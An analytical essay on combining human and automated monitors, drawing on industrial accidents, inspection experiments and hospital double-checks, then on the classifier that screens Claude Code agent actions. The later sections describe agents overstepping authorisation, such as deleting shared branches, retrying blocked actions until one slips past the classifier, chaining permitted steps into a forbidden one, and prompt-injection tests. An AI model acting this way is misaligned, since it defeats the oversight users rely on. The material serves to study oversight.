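Whether or not it is blameworthy, reliance changes how many violations get past both checks. The share that both miss is:

joint miss rate = share the monitor misses × share of those that the person also misses

Suppose a person working alone misses 20% of violations and a monitor misses 10%. If their misses are independent, the person will also miss 20% of the violations that the monitor misses, so together they will miss 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%. A designer might then reasonably promise a tenfold improvement over the person alone.

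However, the 20% miss rate was for a person working without a monitor. With one, the same person may look much less often and miss 70% of the violations the monitor fails to report. The 70% is invented, but the volunteers in the constant-reliability groups in 1993 missed about 67%. The joint miss rate becomes 0.10 × 0.70, or 7%. This is three and a half times the rate the designer promised, but still about a third of the rate without a monitor.

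Monitors can also stop working without any sign that they have stopped, which is a silent failure. If this monitor is dead 5% of the time, it misses every violation during that time and 10% of the rest:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5%

The person still misses 70% of these, so the joint miss rate rises to about 10%.

| Arrangement | Monitor misses | Person misses, out of those | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
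| Person alone | No monitor | 20% of all violations | 20% (person only) |
| Independent checks | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Person relies on the monitor | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| Same, and the monitor is dead 5% of the time | 14.5% | 70% | 10.2% |
| Same, and the person has stopped looking | 14.5% | 100% | 14.5% |

Even in the last row, the arrangement misses fewer violations than the person did alone. If the person misses 70%, the monitor would have to be dead about 21% of the time before adding it made things worse. People's tendency to rely on a good monitor is therefore not enough reason for a designer to reject it. Improving the monitor is also likely to help. If it missed only 5% of violations while working and had no dead time, the joint miss rate would be at most 5%, even if the person never looked.

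All these figures assume that the person responds to every real alarm. Suppose frequent false alarms lead them to ignore a quarter of real ones, and that they don't discover those violations in any other way. A monitor that never stops working raises an alarm for 90% of violations, so the person ignores alarms for 22.5% of all violations. Adding the 7% that neither notices gives 29.5%, which is worse than having no monitor. The monitor stops being useful once the person ignores about 14% of real alarms. In this example, reduced compliance with alarms can do more damage than any amount of reliance on the monitor.

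Anyone measuring how well a person and a monitor work together should therefore record the person's miss rate while the monitor is in use, particularly for violations the monitor doesn't report. The 2% figure comes from multiplying two miss rates from separate tests, so the actual combined miss rate may never have been 2%.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

Both monitors that should have revealed a failing power grid were not working on the afternoon of 14 August 2003, when about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. The US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed the events in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

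FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, used alarm software to alert its operators when a line failed or a reading crossed a limit. The regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), had a separate tool called a state estimator, which combines measurements from across the grid to calculate the grid's condition. A second program uses the result to work out whether the grid could withstand losing another line.

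| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator gave poor results because a line's status was wrong. An analyst switched off its automatic five-minute runs to correct the problem. |
| About 13:00 | The analyst fixed the problem but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on. |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working. The operators had no indication of this. |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility telephoned about a line that had briefly tripped. FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm for it. |
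| About 14:40 | MISO noticed that the estimator wasn't running and restarted it, but it lacked the status of another failed line and still gave poor results. |
| 15:05 | FirstEnergy lost its first major line, which had touched a tree. |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | It lost two more. |
| 16:04 | MISO's estimator was working fully again. |
| 16:06 | Another major line failed, and the collapse began to spread. |

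FirstEnergy's technical staff knew of computer trouble before the operators did. Automatic messages alerted them when the main server for the alarm software failed at 14:41 and its backup at 14:54. The staff had restarted the servers by 15:08, but they did not check with the control room whether the alarms were working, and the alarms were still down. The operators went more than an hour without understanding that their alarms had failed.

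The operators' reliance on the alarms also made other evidence less convincing. Outside callers reported problems on the operators' lines, but the task force found that the operators discounted these reports based on their own outdated information. The alarms' silence made the callers seem mistaken, which an obviously broken alarm system would not have done.

Soon after the first major line failed at 15:05, a working state estimator could have shown that the grid could no longer safely withstand losing another. Operators would then have had up to an hour to act. The task force concluded that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the failure at 16:06 could have prevented the wider blackout. It is less certain that anyone would have ordered such a drastic step in time.

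The two tools seem to have failed for separate reasons, one a software fault and the other a forgotten setting. Neither was fully usable between 14:14 and 16:04. Overlapping failures are rarer than single failures but not negligible. If two independent monitors are each down without anyone noticing 5% of the time, both are down 0.25% of the time, or about 22 hours a year. Regular checks that each monitor is working would reduce this by shortening the unnoticed failures.

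### When two monitors share a blind spot

Separate failures must coincide for a violation to go undetected, but a common cause is a single fault or blind spot that makes both monitors miss the same violation. Multiplying their individual miss rates then underestimates the chance that both miss it, even if the human stays as attentive as before.

Return to the person who misses 20% of violations and the monitor that misses 10%. Suppose both depend on one sensor, and faults in that sensor hide 5% of violations from both of them. The person's remaining misses are 15% of all violations and the monitor's are 5%. If these remaining misses are independent within the other 95% of cases, the joint miss rate is:

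0.05 + 0.95 × (0.15/0.95) × (0.05/0.95) = 5.8%

This joint rate is almost three times the expected 2%, even though testing the person and the monitor separately would still give 20% and 10%. Adding a third monitor of the same quality on the same sensor reduces the joint rate only to about 5.0%, compared with the 0.2% expected under independence. No number of monitors reading that sensor can bring the rate below 5%, so the money would be better spent on a second source of information.

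The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* had several checks with this weakness. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated its grounding and published *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* in 1997. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with about 1,500 people on board. At about 12:52, less than an hour into the voyage, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's heading and speed. Dead reckoning does not account for sideways drift from wind and current.

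The receiver chirped briefly and showed small letters on its screen to indicate the change. Nobody responded, and the autopilot kept using the receiver's positions as if they were accurate. Over the next 33.5 hours the ship drifted away from its intended track while its displays showed it on course. It ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, at 22:25 on 10 June, about 17 miles from where the officers believed they were. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost income came to about $7 million.

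The officers followed their routine of plotting the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took each position from the GPS receiver. The autopilot also had an alarm that compared the GPS position with its own dead-reckoning estimate. Once the receiver was using dead reckoning too, both estimates came from the same heading and speed. The alarm stayed silent because the estimates agreed, which seemed to confirm the ship's position but added no new information about it.

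Other sources on board could have exposed the error, including a working Loran-C receiver, which finds a position from radio transmitters on land. The officers kept it as a backup in case GPS failed and did not routinely compare the two. The error grew to 17 miles over 33.5 hours, an average of about half a mile an hour. At a steady rate, hourly comparisons would have shown a 2-mile gap within about four hours, more than a day before the grounding. The real drift would have varied with the wind and current, but even a much later comparison would have left plenty of time to correct the course.

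The crew had a later chance to notice the danger, using the depth sounder. They normally set its alarm to sound when there were 3 metres of water under the ship, but on this voyage it was set to zero. The NTSB concluded that setting the alarm correctly, or checking the depth reading, might have alerted the officer on watch as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

Buoys also gave the officers independent evidence, but the officers interpreted it using the GPS position. At about 19:20 the ship passed a buoy that the chief officer mistook for the one at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes, which was about 15 miles away. He had identified it by radar because it appeared about where the GPS had led him to expect a buoy. The next officer on watch never saw the following buoy and carried on because the GPS still showed the ship on track. A buoy sighting is an independent check only if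 the officer reads the buoy's markings or light before comparing it with the chart.

A designer can look for this problem by listing where each check gets its information. On the *Royal Majesty*, the hourly plot and the autopilot's alarm both relied on the GPS receiver, so they should have counted as one check on the ship's position. Loran-C and the depth sounder would each have been listed as a separate source. The list should also include shared power supplies, software, settings and assumptions, because one mistaken setting can silence the alarms on two separate sensors.

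## Adding a second person

An organisation that doubts whether one supervisor will notice a violation can assign two. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) calculates that two independent inspectors who each find 70% of the targets should find 91% between them. But people who know that a colleague is also checking may work differently than they would alone.

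People may put in less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. For example, people clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when others are clapping or pulling with them. Loafing is more likely when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the partner is good at the task, and when both people do exactly the same work. People may also put in more effort if they think their partner is weak, which is called social compensation.

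A supervisor who loafs opens fewer logs or reads them less carefully, so the pair catches less than expected from the arithmetic. A supervisor who compensates does more checking than they would alone, and the pair may catch more than expected. Both reactions depend on what the supervisor thinks of their partner, so a very reliable partner's work may get a less careful second check than a mediocre partner's.

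Loafing can make a large enough crew worse than one person. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) cites a calculation of this kind by the political scientist Scott Sagan. Suppose one person catches 90% of violations, and each added colleague lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points. Two or three people then catch about 94% between them, four catch 91% and five catch only 83%.

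### Two people watching the same automation

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that an automated aid failed to announce, and as likely to follow the aid's wrong instructions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. In it, 144 students used a simplified flight simulation, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Participants knew that the aid could make mistakes and that their gauges were always right.

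On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either figure. Skitka didn't record how often anyone looked at the gauges, so the result doesn't show that crew members loafed. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, and only the pilot could press the response buttons. A co-pilot might therefore have noticed something wrong without getting the pilot to act on it.

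Researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin measured checking directly. Their participants ran a simulated chemical plant, and one of their three tasks was to supervise an automatic controller. The controller displayed a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action it was about to take. To verify this, participants had to click buttons that revealed the raw data, and the software logged every click.

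In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) divided 46 people into three groups. Those who believed a partner was monitoring the same controller checked it less often than those working alone, and were more likely to miss its failures. Among those with a partner, people who expected feedback on their own monitoring checked more than those who expected none.

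Cymek, Jahn and Manzey then asked whether two people together would still check more decisions than one person working alone. They told some of their 36 participants that a partner shared the monitoring task and that only the team's performance would count. These participants fully checked an average of 85 of the controller's 144 decisions, against 112 for participants working alone. Over the 48 minutes, participants who were told they had a partner checked slightly less, while those working alone checked more.

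Between them, the two members of each pair checked an average of 125 of the 144 decisions, compared with 112 for solo participants. Two people who each checked as often as a solo participant, and chose independently which decisions to check, would have covered about 137. Loafing therefore removed about half the expected gain. The difference between pairs and solo participants was not statistically significant, but an experiment this small could easily miss a real one. The controller never failed, so the experiment did not test whether people would detect a failure.

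*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments that measured how often people checked an automated system and how many of its failures they found. Participants who had a partner and expected no individual feedback made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. The pairs' combined results were no better than one person's. When participants with a partner expected individual feedback, each checked and detected failures about as well as someone working alone, and the pairs' combined results were better than one person's.

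It is surprising that a 25% loss could cancel the whole benefit of a partner. If one person alone catches 60% of failures, two people who each catch 45% should together catch about 70%, provided their misses are independent. The gain disappears only when a person alone catches about 89%. So the solo participants may have caught nearly everything, the partners may have missed the same failures, or the remaining gain may have been too small to detect.

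Having the second person do nothing but watch, as the Robinson crew could have done, may work better than asking both people to watch part-time, but these experiments didn't test that arrangement.

### Checking after a robot

People can look as much as before and still catch less. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked students to search 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred except inside a small square that the students moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of each board they inspected and for how long.

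Half the participants worked alone. The others believed that an industrial robot had already inspected the boards, and they saw its marks around the defects. These marks were scripted to be correct for the first 240 images and to omit 5 of the 24 defects in the last 80.

Among the 42 participants in the analysis, those working after the robot found 3.3 of these five defects on average, against 4.2 for those working alone. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how much of the boards they inspected or how long they took, and both said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working after the robot looked over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. A log of opened screens would not reveal such a lapse in attention.

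The result is less certain than it looks. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Also, the statistical comparison of effort covered only the first 240 images, but all the missed defects were in the last 80.

Even if the effect is real, the robot was worth having. People working alone missed about 20% of all defects. The robot missed about 5%, and participants missed a third of those, so together they would miss less than 2% if participants left the robot's correct marks in place.

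### Seeing the first verdict

The students could see the robot's verdict before they gave their own. Cymek tested whether seeing the first verdict matters when both inspectors are people, in two experiments with simulated mammograms. Participants searched noisy images for a rare letter E, either alone or as the first or second inspector in a pair. In one experiment, the second inspectors saw no marks from the first inspection. In the other, they saw marks supposedly made by their partner, which were again scripted. The marks were correct for 240 images, then absent for the last 80.

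| | Marks hidden: targets found (of 9) | Marks visible: targets found (of 9) | Marks visible: seconds per image | Marks visible: false alarms in 320 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | 3.58 | 3.21 | 7.62 | 1.58 |
| First inspector | 4.47 | 4.00 | 8.89 | 3.84 |
| Second inspector | 4.10 | 3.05 | 7.02 | 0.42 |
| Pair combined | 6.38 | 6.06 | 16.04 | 4.28 |

Pairs found far more targets than individuals in both experiments, but they also raised more false alarms. They found slightly more targets than would be expected from two inspectors working independently, 71% against 64% with hidden marks and 67% against 59% with visible ones. The hidden-mark percentages are averages over the whole experiment, while the visible-mark percentages come from the last 80 images.

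Second inspectors who saw marks spent less time on each image than first inspectors, but they were not significantly faster than people working alone or significantly worse at finding targets. The shorter times are therefore not clear evidence of loafing. The test may also have been too easy, because eighty images without a single mark could have alerted second inspectors that something had changed. They did inspect slightly more of each image near the end. A good colleague who misses one target in twenty would not alert them in this way.

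Cymek describes an earlier study with Manzey in which seeing a partner's verdicts did more harm. Participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. When they could see the verdicts of a highly reliable partner, they checked much less and caught fewer defects. They didn't loaf when the verdicts were hidden. Pairs outperformed individuals whether or not the verdicts were visible. A busy supervisor has more in common with these participants than with someone who only inspects images, so hiding the first verdict is the safer choice. The benefit probably depends on workload and on how reliable the first checker seems.

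### Double-checks in hospitals

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. ECRI's *Independent double checks* defines an independent check as two people checking separately, without knowing each other's results. For example, a pharmacist calculates a chemotherapy dose and prepares the syringe, and a nurse then repeats the calculation from the original order. In a primed check, one nurse gives the other information that may influence the result. If the first nurse holds up a syringe and says "five millilitres, as ordered", the second may confirm the volume without working out whether it was correct.

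Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses did a primed check for 92.5% of them and an independent check for only 1.0% (36 doses). The rest had an incomplete check or none.

For these doses, double-checking was not significantly associated with errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. This result applies mainly to primed checks, because the 36 independent checks were too few to judge.

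Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which double-checking was optional. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses they double-checked, a statistically significant difference. Perhaps people check more actively when they have decided a check is necessary. But the nurses who volunteered may have been more careful in general, and an observational study can't easily separate the two explanations.

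Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, or one fewer error in about 1,160 doses. If each double-check in that comparison had also taken 6.4 minutes, preventing one error would have taken about 124 hours. This could be worthwhile for a drug that kills at the wrong dose, but hardly for every tablet.

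Two people can check an incorrect step and still miss the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors that nurses could still have stopped at the double-check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses' exchange included the incorrect step, but neither nurse identified the error.

The reasons for primed checks are often practical. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation and interviews in children's units, found that primed checks had become a way to obtain the two required signatures when staff and time were short. Some nurses also thought it pointless to repeat the whole process for a familiar patient and an unchanged dose. Primed checks still produce both signatures, so a manager who counts signatures would conclude that the system was working well.

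Reviews of the wider evidence don't settle whether double-checking works. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found insufficient evidence that it reduces errors or harm, partly because most studies didn't establish whether the checks were independent. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies from industries outside healthcare. It found few, and these did not show that two people detect more errors than one.

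### The EU's two-person rule

The European Union's AI Act requires a second person for some uses of remote biometric identification. The Act defines these systems as AI systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database (quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*). The European Commission's examples include matching a face from CCTV against a database of internet pictures. A face scanner at a stadium gate falls outside the definition if people must step in front of it to enter.

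Under Article 14(5), as reproduced by the compliance firm Blue Note Logic, an organisation using such a high-risk system may not act on an identification or base a decision on it until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

Systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt from the requirement only where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exemption could still be wide, since police and border authorities are obvious users of the technology.

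The rule does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date applies to remote biometric identification, because the Act lists it as a high-risk use in Annex III. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

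Article 14(5) requires both people to confirm a match, whereas in most of the experiments a pair of inspectors succeeds if either one finds the target. Requiring both confirmations reduces false identifications but means that more true ones are rejected. If each reviewer independently accepts 10% of wrong matches, both will accept only 1%. If each also independently rejects 10% of correct matches, the pair will reject 19%.

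The 1% figure again depends on the two reviewers making errors independently. If the second reviewer accepts 60% of the wrong matches that the first has accepted, 6% of all wrong matches get through. In Skitka's crews, having a partner did not make people significantly less likely to follow the aid's wrong instructions. Training about this kind of error did help. Participants who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those who received ordinary training.

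The word "separately" in Article 14(5) suggests independent judgements, but the article doesn't expressly forbid the second reviewer from seeing the first one's answer. Two people could look at the same screen, agree that the faces match and both click "confirm". An organisation that wants an independent second check should have each reviewer open the case on their own screen and record a verdict with reasons before seeing the other's.

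Each reviewer should also know that they will receive feedback on their own accuracy. The Berlin experiments support this more directly than they support hiding the first verdict, because expected feedback restored the benefit of having a partner. The logs the Act requires could supply part of the record, but an organisation also needs cases with known answers to tell whether a reviewer was right.

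Even reviewers who work separately can make the same mistake if both compare the same blurred image with the same photograph. For a decision with serious consequences, at least one of them should look for evidence from another source, such as a record that places the person somewhere else at the time.

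## Reviewing an AI agent's actions alongside an AI checker

An AI agent is a language model that acts on a computer through tool calls, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. Someone responsible for an agent can approve each action personally, or have a second AI model, called a classifier, sort the actions into safe and dangerous. With a classifier, the person might still review every action, review only the actions it flags, or review none.

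Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has offered several of these arrangements. At first it asked the user before every command and file change, though users could turn these checks off. In early 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions before they run. The launch notice, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, described it as safer than skipping the checks but still recommended using it in isolated environments. Anthropic made auto mode the default on individual and team plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that later versions start in it on every plan. For many users, the classifier has therefore replaced the person as the main check.

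### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes what happens to a proposed action:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked. So do edits inside the project folder, because developers can review those later through version control.
2. The classifier checks nearly everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Its fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking.
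3. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same evidence and can clear it.
4. If the second stage also flags the action, the agent receives a refusal with a reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user. If there is no user to ask, it ends the session.

The parts correspond roughly to those of a control room:

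| Role | Industrial plant | Claude Code in auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | A number, such as 40°F in an hour | More than 20 written rules, plus whatever the user has authorised |
| Reading | A temperature or pressure | A proposed action |
| Alarm | A sound or light for the operator | A refusal sent to the agent |
| Operator | Someone at the control panel | The user, who may be doing something else |

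When the alarm goes to the agent, false alarms do little harm because the agent can usually find another way to do a harmless task. But the agent also gets more attempts at a harmful one. If an agent keeps proposing new versions of a forbidden action and the classifier has a 17% chance of missing each one, the chance that one gets through before the third refusal is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. This estimate is pessimistic because Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around a refusal, and a classifier that catches one version will probably catch similar ones.

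A limit expressed in words also needs interpretation, unlike 40°F. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. The classifier has to determine both whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent.

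Actions also differ from readings. A deletion can come without warning, so the classifier has to catch it before it runs, and a series of permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

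Finally, the agent and its checker may share blind spots, which could cause the checker to miss the agent's violations. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. At launch, Anthropic's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which users could also choose as the agent, so a model might be checking its own decisions.

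Anthropic withholds the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls from the classifier so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. This can't remove a misconception that both models acquired in training. It also leaves the classifier with less information. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

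### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many actions tend to stop paying close attention to them, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, while the company's earlier account gave 93%.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that reviewers are inattentive. If 5 in every 10,000 actions were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.95% of all actions. Anthropic says most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they do push back on some requests. But a plan gives people more to disagree with, including matters of taste, so the comparison is only suggestive.

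According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. The Decoder reports that, in an earlier Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave the agent even more freedom.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports evidently fell into both groups). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code is in that file, so reading the prompt more carefully would not make the user much safer.

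Some developers instead watch the agent's output and interrupt when they see a problem. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that these developers review approval requests less closely. That could be a sensible way to divide their attention, but only for actions slow enough to interrupt.

### The August 2026 study

Anthropic's announcement also reports an experiment that directly compared people with the classifier. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

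The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands each caught that the other let through (800 and 6), and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
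| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline resembles the vigilance decrement, but Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start, so some of the drop may reflect differences between people.

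The testers also had little reason to be careful. Anthropic mentions their pay but no reward for catching anything, and they were not working on their own code. Someone protecting their employer's database would probably catch more than 13.6%, but even three times that rate would be only 41%, less than half of what the classifier caught.

A more serious limitation is that Anthropic gives no false alarm rate from this study for either the testers or the classifier. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The commands were also clearly dangerous, but the classifier has most trouble with commands that the user might have authorised. Anthropic was also judging its own product.

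The result is therefore good evidence that people clicking through prompts in somebody else's project catch very little, but weaker evidence about careful reviewers. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic making the narrower claim that, with auto mode, the main risks are "far lower than the average human reviewer".

### Other tests of the classifier

Before the August study, Anthropic had published three tests of the classifier in its account of how it built auto mode:

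| Test set | Size | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
| Real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also clears some actions that the first stage had rightly flagged. The 17% miss rate is the figure most relevant to everyday use and also the least certain. It is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes any case that everyone overlooked. The classifier may do worse on those.

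Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". In August it still advised users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

The August announcement also compares real sessions from May and June 2026. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This fits the experiment's results, but the two groups of users may have been doing different kinds of work.

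Outside firms have tested the classifier at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had already seen some of these attacks, but the classifier also improved on a set that Apollo had withheld.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with the permission checks off, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch. The test is more informative about OpenAI's automatic reviewer. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of attacks succeeded when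 the agent had full access and 5.8% when the reviewer was on, so the reviewer stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test of auto mode, found a far higher miss rate than Anthropic did. The test used deliberately ambiguous requests, which are a harder workload than ordinary use.

### What a person adds

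Suppose a user keeps the classifier on and also approves every action by hand, so that an action runs only if both allow it. The classifier missed 11.0% of the dangerous commands in the August study, and the testers missed 86.4%. If their misses were independent, the share that both missed would be:

0.110 × 0.864 = 9.5%

Adding the person would then raise detection from 89% to 90.5%. The actual gain was smaller, as the testers and the classifier together caught 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Perhaps some commands looked more harmless than others to both people and the classifier.

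So thousands of prompts would raise the detection rate by about half a percentage point. Even that gain depends on people who know about the classifier reading the prompts as carefully as these testers did, which research on complacency gives reason to doubt.

Having the person look only at flagged actions takes far less time. Assume that 5 of every 10,000 actions are harmful. That rate is invented, but Anthropic's earlier figures supply the 17% miss rate and the 0.4% false alarm rate:

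| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 × 0.83 = 4.15 | 9,995 × 0.004 = 40 | About 44 |
| Not flagged | 0.85 | 9,955 | About 9,956 |

The reviewer sees about 44 flagged actions, of which 4 are harmful. At half a minute each, these take 22 minutes to review, while all 10,000 actions would take 83 hours. About one in 12,000 of the unflagged actions is harmful, so a reviewer who samples them at random will almost never find one.

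An organisation that wants to catch more harmful actions could show the reviewer everything that the first stage flags. The reviewer would then spend about seven hours on about 854 flags, of which 4.7 would be real. The extra time would let the reviewer catch roughly 0.5 more harmful actions, but fewer than 1 in 180 flags would be real, which is likely to cause approval fatigue.

A person who checks every action can stop one that the classifier missed, but a person who checks only flagged actions can't. The main contribution of someone who checks only flagged actions is to clear false alarms. If they can approve those actions, they can also let through something the classifier caught, and how much this reduces detection depends on how often they wrongly approve a flag.

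### Experiments with human reviewers

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group of 34 approved or denied every action. For another group of 44, a model sorted the actions in advance and sent participants only ten, including all seven that overstepped.

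The sorting did not help people refuse overstepping actions. Those who saw all 18 actions approved 40.3% of the overstepping ones, and those who saw only the ten referred actions approved 46.1%. The second group spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 in the first, so rushing doesn't explain their higher approval rate. Both groups read the same descriptions of the actions, and telling the second group why each action was referred might have made a difference.

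If reviewers in the earlier calculation approved 46% of the real flags, the arrangement would stop only 2.2 of the 5 harmful actions instead of 4.15. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for dangerous commands, because Yan's overstepping actions included phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which most people were happy to allow. The estimate still supports limiting what a reviewer can approve with one click. Anthropic does this for some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. The classifier never approves these, and a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

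Better information can help reviewers more than fewer prompts do. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, with one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
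| The details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant events linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last display would show that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and the reviewer would have to compare that with the user's rule. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from stating the effect is uncertain, since the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests under each of the last two displays.

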